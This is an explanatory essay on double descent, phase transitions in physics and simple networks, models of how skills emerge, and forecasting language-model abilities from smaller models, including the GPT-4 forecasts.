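Like grokking, double descent is a late improvement on new examples, but it can appear as networks get larger, not just as they train longer. Test error falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Textbooks covered the first fall and the rise, but the second fall surprised many machine learning researchers when it became widely known in 2018 and 2019, although physicists had found it in simple models almost 30 years earlier.

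### The textbook curve

Suppose we measure a wavy curve at ten points, with some random error, and fit a formula to the measurements. If we repeat this many times with fresh measurements, a straight line will come out much the same each time but will always miss the bends. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it can pass through all ten points, but it may swing wildly between them and come out very differently each time. The squared error we should expect on a new measurement is

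$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between the average fitted curve and the true one, variance is how much the fitted curves scatter around their average, and noise is the error in the new measurement. The line has high bias and low variance, and the polynomial has the reverse.

Textbooks illustrated the bias-variance trade-off by drawing test error as a U-shaped curve against model complexity, and advised choosing a model near the bottom. A model with more parameters than data points would be far up the right-hand side. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

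The formula implies a U shape only with the further assumption that variance keeps rising as the number of parameters grows. The formula holds for any model, and Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a model can have both low bias and low variance.

### Networks that fit random labels

By 2016, image-recognition networks with many more parameters than training images were working well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* how poorly existing theory explained this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. One network with 1.65 million parameters got every training image right and 86 percent of test images, without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. They then replaced every training label with a random one and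 retrained the same network. It still fitted all 50,000 training labels, but its test accuracy was 10 percent, the same as guessing.

Learning theorists had tried to guarantee good performance with bounds of the form

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \text{penalty for capacity}$$

The VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of models as the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the family can fit random labels on average. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, so the capacity penalty is close to its maximum and the bound allows almost any test error. These measures also don't depend on whether the labels are true or random, so they can't explain why the same network had a test error of 14 percent after training on true labels and 90 percent after training on random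 ones.

The network fit the random labels, which counts against the possible reply that training confines it to a small, simple subset of the functions it can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network able to reach only simple solutions should have failed to fit those labels.

The bounds are upper limits on error, which remain true even when they are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues did not refute them. A bound that allows 100 percent error doesn't predict that a network will do badly. The textbook curve did predict that, and it was wrong about these networks.

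### Past the interpolation threshold

Belkin and colleagues described a single curve that covers both the textbook U and the success of large networks. They used the term "interpolation threshold" for the point where a model first fits its training data exactly. In one experiment, they classified handwritten digits using random features, which amounts to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. With 10,000 training images, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and went below the lowest point of the U.

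They found the same shape in ordinary two-layer networks, with the peak at the point where the number of parameters equaled the number of training images times the number of classes. For 4,000 images of ten digits, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, produced a similar curve.

Their explanation is that a larger family contains smoother curves that still pass through every data point, and training tends to find them. In a small example with ten data points, they measured the size of the fitted coefficients, which is larger for more jagged curves. The size fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

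Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended this to modern networks. They trained ResNets and simpler convolutional networks on images, and transformers on translation. Deliberately mislabelling up to 20 percent of the training images made the peak higher. Without added label errors, the error on CIFAR-10 only levelled off near the threshold, but there was still a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in translation.

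The peak also appeared along two other axes:

- **Training time.** With mislabelled images, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during a single run.
- **Amount of data.** Some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 examples than on 4,000.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain all three with one quantity, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error peaks where this number roughly equals the number of training examples. A procedure that can fit 20,000 examples is well past the peak when it has 5,000 to train on, and collecting 15,000 more puts it at the peak. A larger network or a longer training run raises the number of examples that the procedure can fit.

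This rule is informal. Nakkiran and colleagues could not specify how wide the range is in which test error can rise, and they chose their cut-off for "almost no error" by rule of thumb. The peak also usually disappeared when they stopped training at the point of lowest test error, although it remained in one case, ResNets on clean CIFAR-100 data.

### The peak in a calculation

Least-squares regression is simple enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose an outcome is 2 times a feature $x$, plus noise. We have one data point, with $x = 0.1$ and noise of 1, so the outcome is 1.2. The only coefficient that fits exactly is 12, six times the true value, because solving for it means dividing by $x$, which multiplies the noise by 10.

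If we add a second, irrelevant feature that happens to equal 1 at this data point, infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.12 and 1.19. If new values of both features are independent and have variance 1, the expected squared error (excluding new noise) falls from $(12-2)^2 = 100$ to about 5. The irrelevant feature helped by absorbing noise that had inflated the first coefficient, though it also made that coefficient much too small.

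Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the general case. (Trevor Hastie also co-wrote the textbook with the warning about zero training error.) They assume many independent features with variance 1, all of which the model includes, and use the smallest coefficients that fit. Gradient descent finds this solution by itself if it starts from zero. Let $g$ be the number of parameters per data point, let the noise have variance 1, and let the squares of the true coefficients add up to 5. For large data sets, the excess risk, meaning the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches

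$$R(g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{if } g<1 \\[2ex] 5\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right)+\dfrac{1}{g-1} & \text{if } g>1 \end{cases}$$

Below $g = 1$ the risk is all variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance.

| Parameters per data point | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
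| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

At $g = 1$ the risk is infinite. Exactly one set of coefficients then fits the data, and these coefficients are generally huge and cancel each other at the training points but not elsewhere. With more parameters, the model can spread the noise over many small coefficients, so variance falls. Bias rises because $n$ data points determine only $n$ of the possible directions, and the model captures a smaller share of the signal.

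A model that always predicted zero would have an excess risk of 5, so fitting the data is worse than ignoring it when there are between about 0.83 and 1.25 parameters per data point. Beyond the peak, the risk falls to a minimum of about 3.47 at $g \approx 1.8$, which is still higher than at $g = 0.5$, and then climbs back towards 5. In this simplest version, the second descent occurs but gives no reason to prefer a huge model. There is no first descent, because the model always includes every relevant feature and so has no bias to remove below the threshold.

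Very large models can perform best under other assumptions. If the model leaves out some relevant features, adding more can reduce bias as well as variance. If every feature is a noisy reading of the same few hidden quantities, extra features help average out the noise. Hastie and colleagues found that in natural examples of this kind, the risk keeps falling as $g$ grows. They also found that in the simplest version, a well-chosen penalty on large coefficients always outperforms the unpenalised fit.

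### Thirty years earlier

Belkin and colleagues suggested that double descent had been overlooked. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or penalised complexity, and people training networks usually stopped early, which hides the peak in test error. The peak is also narrow enough to miss when testing only a few model sizes.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that people had seen double descent long before. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues showed the effect in experiments with artificial data and the same smallest-coefficients regression. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved that in certain settings this regression performs better on either side of the point where data and parameters are equal in number than at that point. In 1992, Anders Krogh and John Hertz analysed a linear network with noisy data and found that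 weight decay could suppress the peak. In 2000, Robert Duin published curves from real data that looked much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

The early physics papers often plotted error against the amount of data per parameter, so someone deciding how large to make a network could easily have missed the charts' relevance. The results also covered simple linear methods. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues went significantly further by demonstrating the effect in two-layer networks and random forests. Belkin and colleagues had themselves cited a 1997 paper by Bös and Opper as an earlier observation of the effect in neural networks.

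The statistician Leo Breiman had also raised the wider puzzle in 1995, when he asked why neural networks with so many parameters don't overfit. The same year, as Wilson recounts, David MacKay wrote that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with "more parameters than the number of data points". In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalization than their number, though Zhang and colleagues note that his bound doesn't cover the type of network they used.

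### Was the theory wrong?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, defend the U-shaped curve by arguing that people had put the wrong quantity on the horizontal axis. In Belkin and colleagues' forest experiment, the axis first shows the number of leaves on a single tree, then switches to the number of trees once that tree can grow no further. Curth and colleagues varied these separately. Error followed a U or L shape as each tree gained leaves, and adding trees only reduced it. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

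They found a similar switch in linear regression. Up to the threshold, each new feature adds a coefficient to estimate from the data. Beyond it, the number of estimated coefficients stays equal to the number of data points, and new features only improve the directions those coefficients apply to.

They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one, based on how many training examples a method averages over to make a prediction. A method that averages the 5 nearest of 100 training examples has 100/5, or 20, effective parameters. By this measure, very large forests and regressions are simpler than those at the peak, and the double descent curves become U-shaped.

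Curth and colleagues left the study of deep networks to later work. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied a similar count to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the effective number of parameters on test images also decreases past the threshold.

This keeps the U-shaped curve valid as a description, but it would have been little help to an engineer choosing the size of a network in 2010. The engineer sets the raw number of parameters, and the textbook curve did not imply that raising it would eventually lower the effective number.

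Wilson's defence is that theorists already had bounds that handle large networks. These bounds penalise the complexity of the particular solution that training finds and ignore how many others the network could have represented. One version, whose basic form dates from 1984, uses the number of bits $C$ needed to store the trained model in compressed form. With $n$ training examples, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

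$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, a network that compresses to 2,000 bits has a test error at most about 12 percentage points above its training error, however many parameters it started with. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes can't be compressed to that size, because anyone with the images could use it to recover the labels, which take about 166,000 bits to store. The bound then allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Unlike VC dimension, compressed size distinguishes the two networks in the random-label experiment.

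Wilson also reproduces the supposedly mysterious behaviour with much simpler models. A polynomial of degree 150, with larger penalties on higher powers, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly.

This is good evidence that double descent doesn't contradict learning theory as a whole, but weaker evidence that the theory anticipated it. Wilson's example of a tight bound, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters, dates from 2022. Using such a bound also requires first training the network and measuring how far it compresses. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks tend to find more compressible solutions, and without an answer the bounds don't imply that error will fall again. New explanations of double descent are still appearing, such as *Understanding Double Descent through Universal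 Compression* (2026).

### A surprise about theory

Double descent differs from the other cases because no model gained a new ability. The networks past the peak classified the same images as the smaller ones, with fewer mistakes. Engineers had been getting better results from larger networks for years, so double descent mainly surprised people who trusted the textbook curve. They had treated a pattern from small models as a general law, and the theory that might have corrected this mistake was incomplete or little known outside its own field.

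The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger language model will suddenly do something new. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, including that of Kaplan and colleagues, and attributes this to early stopping and other methods that discourage overfitting. Effective model complexity may also explain it, because a language model trained on most of its text only once never comes close to fitting that text perfectly, and so stays below the threshold. But double descent does show that a trend can reverse just beyond the tested range. In this case, extrapolating the trend would have made larger models look worse than they are.

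The peak and the second descent in linear models were *foreseen* by Vallet, Opper and their colleagues. Similar behavior in neural networks was *foreseeable with the means of the time*, because researchers in the late 1990s had the physicists' results and could train a network with 50 hidden units.

The location of the peak for a modern deep network was *foreseeable only with later means*. With Nakkiran and colleagues' rule, a developer can estimate it without test data by watching how quickly training error approaches zero as networks grow. How far test error will fall after the peak is *not foreseeable without running the system*, at least for deep networks. Even in linear regression, the size of the drop depends on how the features relate to the outcome, which a developer working with real images or text doesn't know.

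## What do phase transitions in physics tell us about machine learning?

The peak in double descent occurs at a threshold, and physicists have long studied systems that change abruptly at thresholds. Steinhardt took the term "phase transition" from physics, along with the principle that a change in quantity can bring a change in kind, which he credits to the physicist Philip Anderson. Other researchers use the same source to draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can predict what large networks will do.

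### More is different

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. He argued that each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the fundamental laws.

His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never turns into its mirror image. So although the flipping slows gradually across the series, the concept of handedness goes from useless for ammonia to essential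 for sugar.

Anderson's examples also vary in how hard they were to foresee. By the mid-nineteenth century, scientists had worked out the regularity of crystals without complicated reasoning. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, went unexplained for 30 years after physicists had every law they needed to explain it.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Anderson as a reason to expect abrupt changes in large networks that cannot be predicted from isolated neurons or single training updates. That may well be true, but forecasters extrapolate from whole networks ten or a hundred times smaller than the one they care about, not from isolated neurons. Anderson warned against extrapolating from "a few particles", which is a much larger extrapolation. He also thought there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems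 and truly complex ones, such as cultures. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone, and notes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it.

### A magnet losing its magnetism

An iron magnet loses its magnetism when heated to about 770°C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. The order parameter, here the magnetisation $m$, measures the structure that appears or disappears. It is 1 if all the atoms' spins point the same way and 0 if equal numbers point up and down. The critical point is the temperature $T_c$ at which the magnetisation falls to 0.

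Each spin tends to line up with the others, while heat knocks it out of line. In the simplest model, every spin interacts equally with every other. As Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, recounts, the magnetisation of an infinite system then satisfies

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{T_c}{T}\,m\right)$$

The right-hand side is the average alignment of one spin when the rest have magnetisation $m$. At half the critical temperature $T_c$ (measured from absolute zero), $m$ is 0.96. It falls to 0.53 at 90 percent of $T_c$ and 0.17 at 99 percent, and above $T_c$ the only solution is zero. This is a second-order transition, in which the order parameter changes continuously but has a kink at the critical point. In a first-order transition, such as water freezing, the order parameter jumps. The old phase can then persist past the transition temperature, which is why very pure water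 can stay liquid below 0°C.

Only an infinite system has a true kink or jump. The average magnetisation of $N$ spins comes from adding up $2^N$ arrangements, each with a weight that varies smoothly with temperature, and a finite sum of smooth functions is smooth. As $N$ grows, the change happens over a narrower range of temperatures. A lump of iron has so many atoms that nobody could tell the change from a true kink or jump. It is less clear what to count in a neural network. A language model may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but if an ability depends on a handful of attention heads, the relevant number may be small, closer to the number of atoms in an ammonia molecule than in a lump of iron.

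### Steinhardt's evidence from other sciences

Steinhardt surveyed other fields in an appendix to see how often changes in quantity bring changes in kind, and he gave the survey about as much weight as his four cases from machine learning. He found such changes throughout the sciences, especially in biology, which he considers the best comparison because evolution and training both optimise complicated objects made from simple parts. For instance, haemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently because of a property that small molecules can't have, and even a fruit fly's eye, which is near the minimum for detecting objects, has 16,000 cells.

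He argued that findings in biology and physics often carry over to new conditions despite emergence. He also argued that machine learning should resemble those fields more than economics, because experiments on networks are easy to control. He proposed judging this by whether researchers found robust regularities in machine learning over the next five years.

The examples support the claim that large changes are common. They say less about sharpness or foresight:

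| Example | Was the change sharp? | Did anyone foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few transistors make a radio, thousands make a microprocessor | No, circuits can grow step by step | Yes, engineers design a circuit before building it |
| Large populations support specialised trades and mass production | No | Adam Smith linked specialisation to the size of the market in 1776, long before Ford |
| Haemoglobin takes up oxygen | Steep but continuous | Nobody was there to forecast it |
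| A quantum computer with 20 million qubits could break much of today's encryption | Possibly, for a given length of key | Yes, Peter Shor published the algorithm in 1994 |
| Uranium sustains a chain reaction | Yes | Yes |

The quantum computer is an odd item on Steinhardt's list of surprises, because no machine of that size existed when he wrote. He could include it only because theorists had already predicted what it would do. Siloles are a better example, because they glow when packed together, while packing makes many other light-emitting molecules glow less.

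We also can't use the survey to estimate how often growth changes a system qualitatively, because Steinhardt collected only cases in which it did. He didn't collect cases in which growth only made something bigger, such as a larger heap of sand or a longer fence. It would be odd to expect no qualitative changes in machine learning, but we can't infer from the survey how many to expect per tenfold increase in scale.

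### Uranium

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let $k$ be the average number of further splits that each split causes. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so $k$ rises smoothly with size. As long as $k$ is below 1, a single split leads on average to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

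splits. That makes 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once $k$ passes 1, the chain keeps growing until something stops it.

The energy released therefore changes abruptly while $k$ changes gradually. An experimenter who watched only for an explosion would have no warning, but the threshold can be predicted from neutron counts. The reciprocal of the total is $1-k$, which falls steadily to zero, so plotting the reciprocal of the neutron count against size shows roughly where the reaction will sustain itself. Fermi's team used such measurements as they added layers to their pile.

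Physicists used theory to estimate the critical mass of uranium-235 years before the first uranium bomb exploded in August 1945. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated it at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. Their estimate was too low mainly because they assumed that neutrons split uranium much more readily than they do. By April 1943, Robert Serber was teaching new arrivals at Los Alamos that the critical mass was about 60 kilograms.

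### A jump that physicists calculated

Some simple networks have actual phase transitions. A perceptron multiplies each of its $N$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Suppose a "teacher" perceptron, whose weights are all +1 or −1, labels $\alpha N$ random inputs, so $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight. A "student" perceptron of the same design must learn the teacher's weights from these examples.

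Around 1990, several physicists, including Géza Györgyi, calculated that the student would improve gradually only up to a point, then jump to perfection. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reports that test error can drop discontinuously to zero when weights are discrete.

Kinzel explains the jump for a student whose training is very noisy. Let $R$ be the overlap between student and teacher, which is 1 if all their weights agree and 0 if half do. The test error is $\arccos(R)/\pi$. Students close to the teacher make fewer mistakes, but there are far fewer of them, and training settles where the balance

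$$f(R) = a\,\frac{\arccos R}{\pi} - S(R)$$

is lowest. Here $a$ is the number of examples per weight multiplied by how strictly training penalises mistakes, and $S(R)$ is the logarithm of the number of possible students with overlap $R$, divided by $N$.

With little data, the mediocre students dominate because there are so many of them. At $a = 1.69$ they tie with the single perfect student, and their test error is still about 30 percent. Past that point the perfect student is the better solution, so the error should drop to zero. But the mediocre solution remains a local minimum until $a = 2.08$, and training can stay stuck there, like water that stays liquid below 0°C. A theory of a first-order transition may therefore give a range for when the change will happen rather than a single point.

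Without noise, the calculated threshold is about 1.249 examples per weight. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, gave an early proof that the transition occurs, using 2.0821 examples per weight. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the physicists' formula was right. They also found that the efficient algorithm they studied needs more data than the threshold. For a student with 1,000 weights, about 1,249 examples contain enough information for perfect generalization, but the algorithm needs about 1,493. They knew of no efficient algorithm that succeeds between those two numbers.

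Another of their examples has an even sharper transition. The teacher's label now depends on whether the weighted total is large or small, regardless of its sign. Even an ideal student can only guess until it has one example per weight, but it can be perfect with more than that. The efficient algorithm does no better than guessing until it has 1.36 examples per weight, and it becomes perfect at about 1.566. Someone watching the test scores would see no warning over most of this range, but the theory gives the thresholds to within about a percent.

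These jumps don't carry over directly to language models, whose weights vary continuously. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) showed that for networks with continuous weights and smooth responses, test error eventually falls as a power law. Barbier and colleagues also found that the error declines smoothly for a perceptron with continuous weights.

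### Models of how skills appear

More recent work uses networks that train in the ordinary way, on data simple enough to analyse. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on five versions of the sparse parity task that Barak and colleagues used. Each version depended on its own 3 bits out of 32, and the $k$-th appeared with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.6}$.

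Their model represents the strength of each skill as the product of two parameters. Each parameter grows in proportion to the other, so progress is slow while both are small and then speeds up. The strength of skill $k$ after time $t$, as a share of its final value, is

$$r_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + C\,e^{-c\,k^{-1.6}\,t}}$$

where $C$ depends on the starting strength and $c$ sets the overall speed. This is a smooth S-shaped curve, though it looks abrupt on a chart of the whole run. It implies that the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first to appear, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

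Nam and colleagues fitted the model's speed to a network trained on a single skill, then used it to predict when all five skills would appear. The skills emerged at about the predicted times, though the network took longer than the model to perfect them. A transformer trained with different frequencies also followed the predicted pattern. The same approach worked for data and model size, with a skill needing about 800 examples of its own and about 4 hidden units.

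In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The classes determine which properties an entity can have, so a man can walk, for example, but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar after about 100 training steps, and only later began to infer which properties suit which entities, including pairs it had never seen together.

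They explain this last step with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a connected whole. Each pairing in the training text links an entity to a property in a graph. With few links, the graph consists of small fragments. Once the number of links passes roughly $\sqrt{EK}$, where $E$ and $K$ are the numbers of entities and properties, one cluster begins to include a large share of the graph. For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the size of one class, this takes about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. A network could then infer that "lawyer" can go with "walk" because both connect to "man".

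The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties will double the training needed, and it did on two measures of how well the model matched properties to entities. But on a related task, unscrambling sentences, quadrupling the properties multiplied the training needed by about eight. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for that figure, which also changed when they doubled the number of entities.

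In both studies the researchers created the data, so they knew which skills a model could learn from it. Nobody has a list of the skills a model can learn from ordinary text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still treats as an open problem whether researchers can forecast the threshold for an ability from small-scale measurements.

### Is a jump in a score emergence?

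In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that most claims of emergence in language models misuse the term. In complexity science, they say, a system has an emergent property only if a few large-scale variables can predict its behaviour without the small-scale details. For example, engineers can use pressure, density and velocity to calculate how water flows, without following each molecule. Under this definition, an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may go from failing to working perfectly when someone writes the last line, without any new kind of organisation.

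They also doubt that scale is comparable to temperature. Temperature is one number, while "scale" covers an enormous body of human text and billions of interdependent parameters. Training adjusts each parameter individually, whereas the atoms in a magnet are identical. So researchers can't establish a phase transition from a chart of scores and have to look inside the network.

Havlík, who considers these abilities genuinely emergent, points out that they belong to the whole network, but this doesn't give the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. A better reply is that some networks seem to meet their standard. Nanda and colleagues found that five frequencies and a rule for combining them were enough to describe a network that adds modulo 113. Lubana and colleagues count a jump as emergence only if several tasks improve together and the network has learned an underlying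 structure that accounts for the improvement. Krakauer and colleagues themselves accept a language model as a candidate because its loss dropped as it formed an internal representation of syntax.

Steinhardt could also reply that his argument doesn't depend on their definition. If a larger model is suddenly able to break into computer systems, its developer has a problem whether or not a few variables describe how it does so.

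Their definition does matter for forecasting, though. Surprisingly, emergence in their sense makes a system easier to predict, because a forecaster can track the few important variables and ignore the rest. A new ability is worrying when nobody has found such variables for it.

### From "sharp" to "unpredictable"

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) argues most directly that a sharp change can be unpredictable. It gives a theory of how a single attention head learns to copy as training data grows. With the standard form of attention, the transition is first-order and nothing observable changes beforehand, so the paper calls the onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". With a simplified, linear form, the transition is second-order, and the head then moves smoothly towards copying.

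Yet the same theory describes where the transition lies, and the paper proposes using it to predict how the onset depends on model size and data. The onset is therefore unpredictable only to someone who watches the head without knowing the theory. The theory also doesn't rule out the early signal Howe found for induction heads, which came from a different head earlier in the circuit and appeared during training.

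Extending a flat curve of past scores can't predict a sharp change, but other methods can. Physicists predicted the uranium and perceptron thresholds by identifying the quantity that controls the change and calculating its critical value. For most abilities of language models, nobody knows what that quantity is, and parameter count is a crude substitute.

Forecasting errors also matter more when a transition is sharp. If an ability grows gradually, a forecaster who is off by a factor of two about the scale at which it develops will be somewhat wrong about how strong it is. If it appears abruptly, the same error can mean predicting no ability in a model that has it in full. Frisch and Peierls correctly predicted that uranium had a critical mass, but their estimate of its size was off by a factor of about 80. A developer with a theory that good would know that an ability was coming, but not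 which model would have it first.

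## Can a large model's abilities be predicted from smaller models?

Physicists could predict when uranium would sustain a chain reaction because they knew which quantity to measure in smaller piles. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the loss, and the usual way to forecast a task score uses it in two steps. First, a scaling law fitted to small models predicts the loss at the computation $C$ planned for the large one. A second curve, fitted to the small models' losses and task scores, then converts the predicted loss into a predicted score:

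$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(L-m)/s}}$$

Here $c$ is the irreducible loss, $m$ is the loss at which the score reaches 50 percent, and $s$ sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

The first step usually works well if the developer trains every model properly. The second is more error-prone, partly because it magnifies small errors in the predicted loss. Suppose $m$ is 2.0 and $s$ is 0.05. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.00 and the model reaches 1.95, the loss forecast is off by less than 3 percent, but the model scores 73 percent instead of the predicted 50 percent.

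### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, even though OpenAI based it only on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. If $p$ is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, the average of $-\ln p$ over the problems fell roughly as a power law:

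$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Suppose a thousandfold increase in computation divides this average by four. If the average starts at 4, the typical success rate rises from about 2 percent to about 37 percent. That rise could look like a new ability on an ordinary chart, but the fall in the average is part of a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered numerical predictions of its performance on the HumanEval coding problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the published chart. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

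However, the formula only works for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally. It gave no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to show. OpenAI also didn't publish enough detail for others to reproduce the forecast.

Performance on one task, Hindsight Neglect, did not follow the trend. In this task, a model reads about a gamble and its result, and must judge from the odds, not the result, whether the person was right to take it. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further fall. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

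### Why scores stray from the loss

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that two models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in task performance. It also cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably.

Predictions from smaller models can be unreliable partly because tasks respond to scale in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some improve steadily, some level off and some get worse, so no simple family of curves fits them all. It also argues that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information. Its method uses a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped curves. Even the S-shaped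 curves were fairly accurate on average, so the unreliability probably matters most for a minority of tasks with unusual curves.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces an additional problem with predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, with nearly all the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives the same two options 0.04 and 0.05. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it picks the wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one.

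### Getting a signal from models that score near zero

When small models all score close to zero, their scores are almost no help in predicting a larger model's score, because a curve that rises steeply at once and one that does so much later fit them about equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. A curve fitted to the near-zero scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100 percent, but it scored 12 percent.

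Researchers have tried three ways round this: giving small models more attempts, training them on the task, and giving them hints.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model try each problem until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. If a model needs 20,000 attempts for one success, its estimated success rate is 0.005 percent, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's score from the smaller models' results. On HumanEval, they predicted 5.987 percent and the model scored 5.990. With a second series of models, trained on different data, they predicted 4.40 percent and the result was 4.28. On a task of guessing films from emoji, they predicted 0.31 percent and the result was 0.26, so the forecast was about 19 percent too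 high.

The first of these results is less impressive than it looks, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much computation. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

Even with such fine measurements, some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks with unusual patterns in the prompt, and on five of them improvement sped up as models grew. (The other three had too few usable measurements.) They proved that a common explanation for sudden abilities, that a task requires several steps, can't account for this speedup if success at each step follows their scaling law. The hardest step would increasingly limit progress, so improvement on the whole task would slow down. They suggest instead that a model may contain two circuits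 for the same task, one of which starts out worse but improves faster as models grow. This fits the curves better, though a formula with more adjustable numbers usually would. If they are right, a forecast based on small models could fail because a circuit that hardly matters in them takes over in a larger one.

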